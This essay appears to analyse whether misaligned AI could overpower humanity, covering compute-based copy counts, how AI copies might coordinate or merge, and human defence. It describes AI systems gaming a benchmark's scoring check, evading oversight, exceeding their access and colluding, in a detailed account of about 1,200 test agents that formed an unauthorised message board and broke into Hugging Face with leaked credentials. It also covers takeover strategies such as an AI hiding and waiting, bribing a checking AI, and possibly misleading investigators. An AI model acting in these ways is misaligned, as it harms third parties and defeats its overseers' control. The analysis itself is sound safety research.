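Manufacturing is a further difficulty, because a design is no use in a war until enough copies have been built. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to solve this with self-replicating machines. Growing from one gram of such machines to a million tonnes takes only 40 doublings. That would take about six weeks if the machines doubled every day, but 40 years if they doubled once a year, as a fast-growing industry might.

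Much therefore depends on whether fast, self-copying machines are possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite ribosomes, the tiny structures in cells that build proteins, as proof that nature allows extraordinary machines. They regard biology as a lower limit on what is possible, because living things are far from the theoretical limits of strength and energy efficiency. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they admit that the particular technologies they name are speculative, but they think it safer to predict that a superintelligence's technology would approach the physical limits.

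Some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, but we can't infer from this how long it would take to invent a version that could build weapons or solar panels. Evolution had billions of years to produce the originals. We can use physical limits to estimate where technology might end up, but the outcome of a war would depend on how much of that technology the AI had by the time people noticed.

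### Hardware, fuel and people

An AI also needs somewhere to run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train its model Grok 4, about as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. Training cost about $490 million and used about 750 million litres of water. Most of the power apparently came from mobile gas turbines at the company's data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI warns that these figures are uncertain because they rely on vague public statements by xAI.

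People have to supply the gas, repair the turbines and replace the chips that fail. An AI that won a war and lost those people might not survive for long. In the bargaining model, this dependence increases the harm the AI would suffer from fighting more than it lowers the AI's chance of winning, since the AI could defeat its opponents but wreck its own supplies. The prospect of that harm could still deter an attack.

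MIRI replies that a superintelligence would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" and wait. In the meantime, companies may give it robots and power stations to run because doing so is profitable. It might also keep some people working for it by paying or threatening them. Human-run hardware therefore offers protection today, but only as long as AI needs people, and an AI that could wait would have good reason to encourage its owners to automate. MIRI also expects the world economy to become so dependent on AI that shutting down the most advanced systems would be very expensive.

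### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first premise more directly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the word "intelligence" confuses capability with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that separating the two defeats the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They argue that humans became powerful mainly by using tools and can use AI as a tool too. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

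In this view, an AI should be compared with humans who have AI tools, not with unaided humans. A chess program easily beats a grandmaster playing alone, but in a conflict outside chess, people could use AI too. This again raises the question of whether those tools would stay on people's side.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in a later restatement in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that a long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from its effects on society. A brilliant system has little effect while it stays in the laboratory. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that they are wrong to infer from gradual effects that AI is like past technologies. She is right, because a technology can spread slowly and still be fundamentally unlike earlier ones. Gradual deployment might even help an AI willing to wait, since each new job would give it a little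 more power without a fight.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that takes over by getting past one obstacle after another. Kraus's version of the objection is that Sable could have failed at each one. It might not have been able to steal its weights if its developers had protected them better, or to hide its aims if they had taken its early warning signs seriously.

MIRI answers that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to work. If each attempt had a 10% chance and their results were independent, ten attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give it 90%. But the results probably would not be independent, because people who discovered one attempt would look for others, so the first failure could cause the rest to fail. The AI would do best with attempts that looked unrelated, or that people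 would blame on someone else.

Some students of international relations object that better technology rarely decides limited wars, in which a country uses only part of its strength for a particular political aim. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States had better weapons of every kind. It spent about $2.3 trillion on the war and withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. The United States could probably have won a total war, but the aim was not worth the cost to Americans.

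The same critics accept that technology is critical in total war, and an AI's attempt to control humanity's future would hardly be a limited war. The comparison with Afghanistan fits better if the AI still needs people. It would then have to make them work for it, as an occupying army does, and they could refuse or sabotage its power supply. Better weapons are less useful for forcing people to cooperate than for destroying an opponent. An AI that did not need people would not have this problem.

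### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks humanity could lose even if AI had none of Bostrom's superpowers. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer would already own a huge amount and could use it to run copies.

He measures computing in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparing it with the brain. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The training budget would then run one copy for

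10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years for one copy, or one year for 317 million copies. Karnofsky rounds this to several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies would not need to sleep, so each could work over four times as many hours as a person with a full-time job.

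A group the size of six per cent of the workforce would not normally defeat the rest, but Karnofsky treats that figure as a starting point. The AI copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. Their number might soon reach billions, and their economy might become at least as large as the human one. He writes that something with human-like skills, a population similar to ours and the aim of disempowering us would be a "civilization-level problem".

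Karnofsky disagrees with people who think AI would be harmless without bodies. He argues that we would be worried if a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could hire people on Earth, make money, control robots remotely and look for weaknesses in military computers, and AI copies could do the same. He assumes that the copies would work together, which is a large assumption, and he thinks they could protect enough of their servers from human attempts to shut them down.

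Even a few AI systems might be dangerous if the world had plenty of computing power not being used for AI. In Karnofsky's example, a single system breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, finds some human helpers and earns money to rent more servers. From the outside, this might look like an ordinary trading firm. Running only a few copies would therefore not keep humans safe unless they also controlled access to the hardware that could run more.

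### A much smaller count

The result is very different with the computing power that companies have actually used. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and describes it as the largest known training run. If a human-level system took the same amount to train and each copy still used 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the calculation would be

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds,

or about 160,000 copy-years. That is roughly the number of people a large technology company employs. Grok 4 is not a human-level system in Karnofsky's sense, so this is an estimate of how many such workers its training budget could support, not a count of workers that exist.

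The second figure is 2,000 times smaller than the first, entirely because of the smaller amount of training. Karnofsky chose 10³⁰ FLOP for a system arriving around 2036. At fivefold growth a year, training would reach that size around 2030, less than five years after Grok 4. But a run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's would cost almost a trillion dollars at Grok 4's prices and use about 620 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany uses in a year. Hardware will get cheaper and more efficient, but perhaps not quickly enough to allow a run that size by 2030. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking forecasters whether anyone would use 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice the Grok 4 figure, before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*).

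The number of copies depends just as much on the compute needed to run each one. Karnofsky assumes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. At that central estimate, Grok 4's training compute would run only about 16,000 copies for a year. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient at running one.

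*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025) starts from actual use instead, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would equal the thinking of about 80 million people if each of its tokens were worth as much as a human one.

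On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million to match an eight-hour day's work. That would reduce the number of workers to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by what a human brain may use, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gave only about 100,000 workers.

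Other estimates count different hardware. AI 2027 forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. If speed and numbers were interchangeable, that would equal 50 million copies at human speed. In October 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

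| Estimate | Computing counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | one training budget of 10³⁰ FLOP | about 317 million copies for a year |
| Same method, Grok 4 | one training budget of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 160,000 copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, token method | OpenAI's capacity to run models in 2025 | about 7 million workers |
| Epoch AI, brain method | OpenAI's capacity to run models in 2025 | about 100,000 workers |
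| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing in late 2027 | about 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI (2026) | memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million frontier agents |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. A running agent is not necessarily doing a person's job, and most of the chips in Li's estimate belong to competing companies, so no single AI would control them all at the start. *Counting AGIs* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that by about 2027 a developer could run "millions of instances" on the hardware it had used for training. His number is between the two extremes.

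### How fast the numbers could grow

A small initial population of AIs might grow quickly. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the number of copies on a fixed budget rose at the same rate, 160,000 would become about 2 million after one year, 27 million after two and 350 million after three. The third-year total would exceed Karnofsky's figure without anyone building another data centre. Emberson and Roodman measured the trend on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so it may not hold for everything a skilled worker does.

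Copies could also pay for more copies. At Grok 4's training cost, 160,000 copy-years would cost $490 million, or about $3,100 each. A copy that earned $60,000 a year could pay for itself and 18 others. Wages would fall as more copies competed for the same work, and the price of computing would rise, but the copies could make a lot of money before each earned only enough to cover its own computing.

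The copies would need to find hardware to rent. According to *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies, so there is room to expand. Epoch AI thinks those companies may control a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as manufacturers produced new chips. Rival companies and governments might also refuse to sell computing power to a competitor.

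The most capable AI systems may also be the least numerous. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it use more computing power on each problem. If the first AI to match top human experts could do so only by using a lot of computing power on each problem, each copy would be expensive to run and there would be fewer of them. A developer might be able to run a few thousand outstanding AI scientists or millions of ordinary AI assistants, but not millions of outstanding scientists, at least until costs fell.

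A larger group does not always beat a better individual. The outline of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* mentions a chess match between Garry Kasparov and "The World", a large group that voted on its moves over the internet. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky uses the match to ask why humans gain so little from combining their efforts. The match can support either side. A superintelligence might beat billions of people in the same way, but adding more copies of a human-level AI might also help less than their number suggests.

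Starting with 160,000 copies rather than several hundred million would therefore mostly give humans more time to respond. A population the size of one company's staff could not defeat humanity in an open fight. If running the copies took as much power as training, they would draw about 35 megawatts, which a single large data centre could supply, so they would be easier to find and switch off. After three years of growth, they might be spread across many countries. If Karnofsky is right about cooperation, humans would come closest to being the AI's equal during those years.

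### Recent evidence about AI's abilities

Karnofsky's argument concerns systems that can do any remote job. When Epoch AI counted digital workers in October 2025, people could still do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much computing they used. As long as that is true, it is wrong to multiply the number of agents that chips can run by the output of a human employee.

A system that fails as an employee can still be useful in an attack, which may need only a few skills. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data. Karnofsky and Bostrom expect an AI to use impersonation and searching for weak points, among other abilities, but controlling a government would require far more than these failed attempts against one research institute.

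This evidence is about work done on computers. It doesn't show whether AI could run mines, chip factories and power stations without human workers, or how quickly it could build new ones. Both arguments eventually depend on this, because a superintelligence would have to turn its designs into machines, and a large population of copies would have to keep its hardware supplied. An AI that could do everything except physical production might be able to cause enormous damage, but it would still need people afterwards.

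## How well AI systems could act together

Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on the copies of an AI working together. If they didn't, humans might be able to deal with them a few at a time, however many there were. Cooperation also matters for the third condition of a fight on comparable terms, that each side can act as a unit. AI systems that cooperated well could be more dangerous than their individual abilities suggest, because a group that pools its work can do things no member could do alone.

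Arguments that AI systems would cooperate well rely on four mechanisms. Copies of one model might share goals. They might communicate quickly and keep a common memory. They might reason so similarly that each can predict the others. AIs with different goals might make binding agreements or merge. Each mechanism has its own requirements, so AI systems could have some of these mechanisms without the others.

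### Copies of one model

Suppose one copy of an AI has a 20% chance of completing its own task, but could abandon it to raise 500 other copies' chances of completing theirs by one percentage point each. On average, this would add five completed tasks and lose 0.2. A copy that cared equally about every task would abandon its own without being paid or threatened.

A copy that cared only about its own task would refuse. Philosophers call a preference like this *indexical*, because what it refers to depends on who has it. Two people who each want to be president have the same ambition in a sense, but they are rivals. Cooperation through shared goals therefore requires copies to care about the same outcomes in the world, and identical weights don't guarantee that. Training that scores each copy on its own task could produce copies that each want a good score for themselves.

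Fast communication would help even copies with slightly different goals act together. A person who leaves a project may need weeks to explain it to a successor, while an AI can hand over its notes in seconds. Developers can also train a model on what some copies have learned and send the result to millions of others. But copies attempting a takeover would need control of the training process to do this. Otherwise they would have to send each other messages through a channel that humans haven't blocked. Developers don't normally train models to exchange their internal states directly, and doing so would probably take some effort.

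Similar reasoning could let copies cooperate without communicating. Suppose two copies of one model play the Attack/Ignore game with the same payoffs. If a copy assigns probability r to the other making the same choice, its expected payoff is 3,000r from ignoring the other and 1,000r + 5,000(1 − r) from attacking. Ignoring is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This calculation is controversial, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. An AI that considered only the effects of its choice would still attack, as in the original game. The calculation works only if each copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. The copies might also be less alike than they seem, since two copies that have spent a week on different tasks have read different things. A simpler benefit of similarity is that copies may find the same solutions obvious, which would give them more of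 the focal points that Schelling described.

### Trading and merging

AIs with different goals would need a way to make their agreements hold. In *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) compares such AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each lacks information the other has. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company serves its owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs than for companies, because two AIs could create a new one to pursue their combined goals.

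For example, suppose one AI values only paperclips and another values only staples. They could build an AI to maximise wP + (1 − w)S, where P and S are the numbers of paperclips and staples and w is a weight between 0 and 1. They would have to bargain over w. With equal weights, the obvious compromise, the new AI would make only paperclips if they took slightly fewer resources to make than staples. The two AIs might do better to agree on how to divide the resources, but they would have to bargain over that too.

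They would also need a procedure that neither could exploit. In one proposal, the AIs agree on a design, build the new AI in a place both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. Neither has to prove anything about its reasoning. One might still keep a hidden copy of itself, although that copy would have few resources left. Developers already combine models by mixing their weights, but there is little reason to think this reliably combines the goals of the originals.

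Dai's 2019 essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that preserving our legal institutions would do little to protect humans if AIs could easily merge, because the AIs would have no reason to use laws among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared life among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. In Hanson's view, people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots protected human property with the same law they used to keep peace among themselves. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has the same problem if AIs become able to merge, because contracts with humans would no longer be part of a system that the AIs needed for their own dealings.

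Dai also thinks some safety measures could make an AI less competitive. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging were a large advantage, controllable AIs would be at a disadvantage against uncontrollable ones.

### Agreements that humans cannot join

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make agreements that exclude humans, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

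This could happen without any special hostility to humans. Suppose an AI promises never to use a certain weapon against anyone who can check its code and has verifiably made the same promise. Other superintelligences could qualify, but humans couldn't. If the AI later discovered such a weapon, its promise would stop it from using the weapon against rivals that qualified, but not against humans.

Yudkowsky also argues that people can't rely on playing AIs off against each other once the AIs can reason about each other's code. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably behave as one agent. Suppose humans ask one AI to check a machine that another has designed. The designer could commit to sharing whatever it gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker could verify this commitment, it would have a reason to approve a dangerous machine, even if the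 two AIs wanted different things and had never communicated.

Both arguments depend on one AI being able to verify what another will do. An AI clever enough to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Yudkowsky himself says that human-level intelligences can't verify this kind of commitment, so the checking example doesn't apply in the middle range of capabilities Goldstein writes about.

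Humans might also make deals with AIs they couldn't inspect. People sign contracts with companies whose internal discussions they never see, because a company that cheats can lose customers or a lawsuit. But this kind of trust works only while humans can punish cheating. Superintelligences that could verify each other's promises could still trust each other after humans had lost that power.

### Reasons to expect friction

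Some people who doubt that AI systems would unite point out that coordination ability comes in degrees, and that current systems can't merge their goals. If this ability grows gradually, they argue, power should concentrate gradually too, and people would notice the harm in time to respond. They expect humans to hand over control while AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. Smarter successors could then deal with any problems from near-perfect coordination.

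Gradual growth would give people warnings, but people would have to act on them. They have long known about the harms of climate change and still find it hard to agree on a response. Leaving the problem to smarter successors is also risky, because the only solution might be for humans to stay in charge.

The same sceptics expect AIs to differ from each other, because competing projects will train different models and developers will adapt a single model to different jobs, which could change its goals. This is a good reason to doubt that all AIs would form one side, but a weaker reason to doubt that a large group could form, because a developer can run millions of copies of the same adapted version. The sceptics reply that even these copies might have indexical preferences, meaning that each copy wants things for itself in particular.

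Their most practical objection is that coordination mainly means synchronising communication and effort without waste. Large organisations lose time because their members duplicate work, wait for each other or misunderstand instructions, even when everyone wants the same result. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs of members who might need to talk. Making the members identical reduces their conflicts of interest, but they still have to decide who does what.

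AIs with different goals might also unite over a shared grievance, such as having no legal rights. The sceptics take this seriously and suggest granting such rights before AIs have a reason to revolt, much as Salib and Goldstein propose.

### When commitments cause conflict

Binding commitments would let AIs trust each other to keep a deal, but the AIs would first have to agree on one. Each will want the deal in the bargaining range that favours it most. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how the power to make unbreakable commitments could lead to conflict at this stage.

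His model has two AIs, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. Before bargaining, each can commit to a procedure for choosing its demand. Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and to accepting no less than half otherwise. Once each knows the other's procedure, they state their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, no division can satisfy both, and each does what it said it would do, which may be to fight.

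Even moderate demands can lead to war. In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides whose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each could expect 0.40 from fighting, so each would accept 0.45 if the other demanded 0.55. But if both commit to demanding 0.55 before either learns of the other's commitment, the demands add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole pot, and they fight.

The AIs end up fighting because they can't take back what they have said. Neither of Goldstein's explanations for the start of a war applies here, since the AIs agree about the odds and trust each other's word completely.

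Waiting to see what the other side does is unsafe. If Alice waits, Bob may commit to a high demand first and leave her to choose between giving in and fighting. She could refuse to learn about his commitments, so that he gains nothing by trying to influence her, but DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same. The AIs could reduce the danger by making their commitments open to renegotiation if their demands clash, but they would have to do this before it was too late.

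DiGiovanni's model is deliberately simple. It includes only two AIs at a time, so it leaves out the effects of reputation, and it also omits what developers might do, such as training AIs to be cooperative. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. The model shows how bargaining could fail but doesn't estimate how often it would.

Even frequent failures to agree might not help humans. AIs that couldn't agree on how to divide the world might still cooperate to take control of it, then fight over the division. But each would know that its share would depend on its strength when that fight began, so it might hold back from the joint effort or try to weaken its partners.

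### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other began working together, and about 700 of them attacked another company. (An agent is a copy of a model that can use software tools and carry out a long task by itself.) The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, whose compute estimates Karnofsky used, and Hjalmar Wijk work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

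OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could leave messages on an internal server that other agents also used, so it asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

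Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answer and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

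This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for private data there that might show how the scoring program worked. On 10 July one agent found and shared working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the units that process its datasets), obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

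The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and attribution

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the message board began and six days after the attack ended. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

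There had been earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the same internal service since May, when one asked for a file it couldn't reach. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

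A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI investigated, took the service offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. The people in charge of incident response still didn't realise how important the communication between agents was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had started a new message board by the next day.

This counts against the argument that people will notice growing coordination and pull back in time. Some people at OpenAI did notice the coordination, and the company acted on part of what they found. However, no human was trying to disrupt the agents' cooperation during the attack. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards it uses in its released products, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

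### How well the agents worked together

By cooperating, the agents reached some results that Wijk and colleagues think agents of similar ability would not have reached alone, even with much more time. For example, agents normally stop running once they submit an answer, so none can observe how the scoring program works. Some left behind a small program that would report back to the message board afterward.

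They also passed work to one another. The agent that started the board shared its notes with a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became a manager and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. The agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that began with this manager.

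The agents developed rules as they needed them. They assigned owners to shared files and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop each other from interfering. When one file disappeared and its owner had gone silent, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the other agent.

Other attempts went badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents overwrote each other's work and set off false alarms. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for checking their signatures, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

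Similar reasoning also had mixed results. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Nobody ever wrote to the first mailbox. The agent that made the second soon tried to write to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague didn't have one.

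The sceptics are right that the agents' coordination was wasteful. About 63,000 of the items on the board were ordinary messages, so if all 1,200 agents had read every one, there would have been about 76 million reads. The agents began using mailboxes partly because the main list had become too long. During the days that the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program, which was their main goal. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

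Still, the agents cooperated well enough to break into a company, despite the waste. Human organisations are wasteful too, and few could recruit several hundred skilled members to a new project in an afternoon. The agents' worst mistake was a false belief, shared by the whole group, about the scoring program. Copies of one model may be especially prone to shared mistakes, because if one copy accepts a weak argument, the others are likely to accept it too.

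### Sacrifice and self-interest

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Others sought out agents with little budget left and urged them to join dangerous experiments. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs in the process. One agent described leaving a program behind for the others as "altruistic", since the agent itself would no longer be running when the results came in.

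But the sacrifice was often small. Many volunteers had nearly run out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. Recruiters argued to at least one agent that it had no score left to lose. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind deleted its own before submitting its answer. It put the risk of spoiling its own task at more than 10% and decided the group would learn too little to justify that risk.

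The agents therefore seem to have cared about both the group's success and their own. Some traded favours, for example by offering to run a program for another agent if it did the same in return. Copies that shared all their goals would not need to make such trades.

### Why some agents did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board, or roughly 40%, took no part in the attack. Many of them were not around at the right time, so this is not a refusal rate. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined, though some may have helped only briefly.

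One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed a plan to trick people into helping. But agents generally joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the full investigation. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computers that the group could use.

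The agents gained access to more systems because they thought it would help them pass a test, and none of their reasons was an ambition to rule. This fits instrumental convergence, but on a small scale and for a limited purpose. The agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the investigation is little help in predicting whether they would join a real takeover attempt.

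One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The incident shows how quickly agents can organise. It is less clear evidence that they could carry out a takeover, which would require them to keep cooperating for much longer while humans actively tried to divide them.

### How far the evidence extends

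Nobody told the agents to form a group, but their training may have prepared them to do it. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. OpenAI also says it trained the main model involved while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. Once agents reached the July board, they received requests from others, which they may have treated as instructions.

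About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model, an internal research system that OpenAI had not intended to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Two different models could therefore cooperate, but OpenAI had made both. The incident is much weaker evidence that models from competing developers, with different training, could do the same.

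The investigators also needed AI help to read the records, many of which ran to millions of words or parts of words. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically accepted the agents' view of their own conduct, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. They also suspect that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

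A controlled experiment could separate some of the possible causes. Researchers could give the same tasks to agents with and without a message board, to models with and without training in collaboration, and to mixed groups from several companies. They couldn't repeat the July test exactly, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and says its own researchers can't use it.

Such an experiment would also need to give the agents something to fight over. In July, one agent's success took nothing away from the others. They were all trying to fool the same scoring program, and a method that worked for one would probably have worked for hundreds. They had no prize to divide, so they never faced the problem in DiGiovanni's model. AIs that took control of the world's resources would have to decide who got what, unless their goals were so similar that the division didn't matter.

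## How well humans could organise a defence

Goldstein treats humanity as a single party, although it has no common government, because he follows the realist tradition in the study of war, which compares the power of the two sides and sets aside the rival interests within each. This works fairly well for a state, which has one army and one treasury, but less well for humanity, because those who might notice an AI takeover, those who might work out what was behind it and those who could stop it belong to different firms and states.

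### Who would have to do what

Detecting a dangerous AI is mostly up to its developer, who tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that independent evaluators do little to check this work, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Models that anyone can download are harder to monitor because people can modify them without the developer knowing.

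Working out who or what is behind an attack often depends on records that belong to somebody else, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

The authority to act is divided too. A government may be able to order a data centre on its own territory to shut down, but not one abroad. Even officials with the right powers might not know when to use them. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response.

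A defence also needs someone willing to pay for it. Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion by switching off its main model, but doing so would rule out a catastrophe. The catastrophe would wipe out the firm's entire value of $50 billion and cost the rest of the world 100 times as much. The firm gains from switching off the model only if the risk of catastrophe is above 2%, while the world as a whole gains if the risk is above about 0.02%. At a risk of 1%, the firm would keep running a model that everyone else would want switched off. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that stops alone may lose its customers to rivals whose models are just as dangerous.

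### Twenty people and six bullets

People who agree about a danger may still fail to act against it. In an example usually credited to Schelling, a man with six bullets in his gun holds up twenty people. If they all rush him, he can shoot at most six before the rest overpower him. But each would rather let someone else go first, so all twenty may obey him.

If all twenty people in a crowd rush a gunman at once and he hits six of them at random, each has a 30% chance of being shot. If only ten rush, the chance is 60%. Someone willing to accept a 40% risk should join only if at least 14 others will, and those others face the same choice. If the gunman threatens to shoot whoever moves first, nobody wants to start, even if everyone is sure that the rest would follow.

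Companies and governments facing an AI could struggle to act together. The first company to shut down its systems might lose its business, and the first country to disconnect from the internet might damage its economy while the others waited to see what happened. An agreed signal would help by letting them all act at the same time.

Organising a defence against an AI would be easier in one way than getting twenty people to rush a gunman, because a government can compensate a company for lost sales but nobody can repay a person who dies. It would be harder in another way. All twenty people can see the gun, whereas an AI that hid its plans would leave many of its opponents unaware that they had a decision to make.

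### When division matters

How much division weakens a defence depends on how many of the defenders have to act. Suppose ten institutions, such as cloud companies and national regulators, could respond to an attack. Each has a 60% chance of acting in time, independently of the others, and the defence works if at least seven do. It would then succeed about 38% of the time.

| Institutions that must act | Success if each is 60% likely to act | Success if each is 90% likely to act |
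|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| At least seven of ten | 38% | 99% |
| All ten | 0.6% | 35% |

Division hurts the defenders only when many of them have to act together. If any one institution could end the threat alone, humans would be much safer with ten unreliable institutions than with one that acted 90% of the time.

Raising each institution's chance of responding from 60% to 90% would be hard. Each has to detect the attack, attribute it, have the authority to respond and accept the consequences of responding. If an institution succeeds at each step 88% of the time, it gets through all four only about 60% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to succeed at each step more than 97% of the time.

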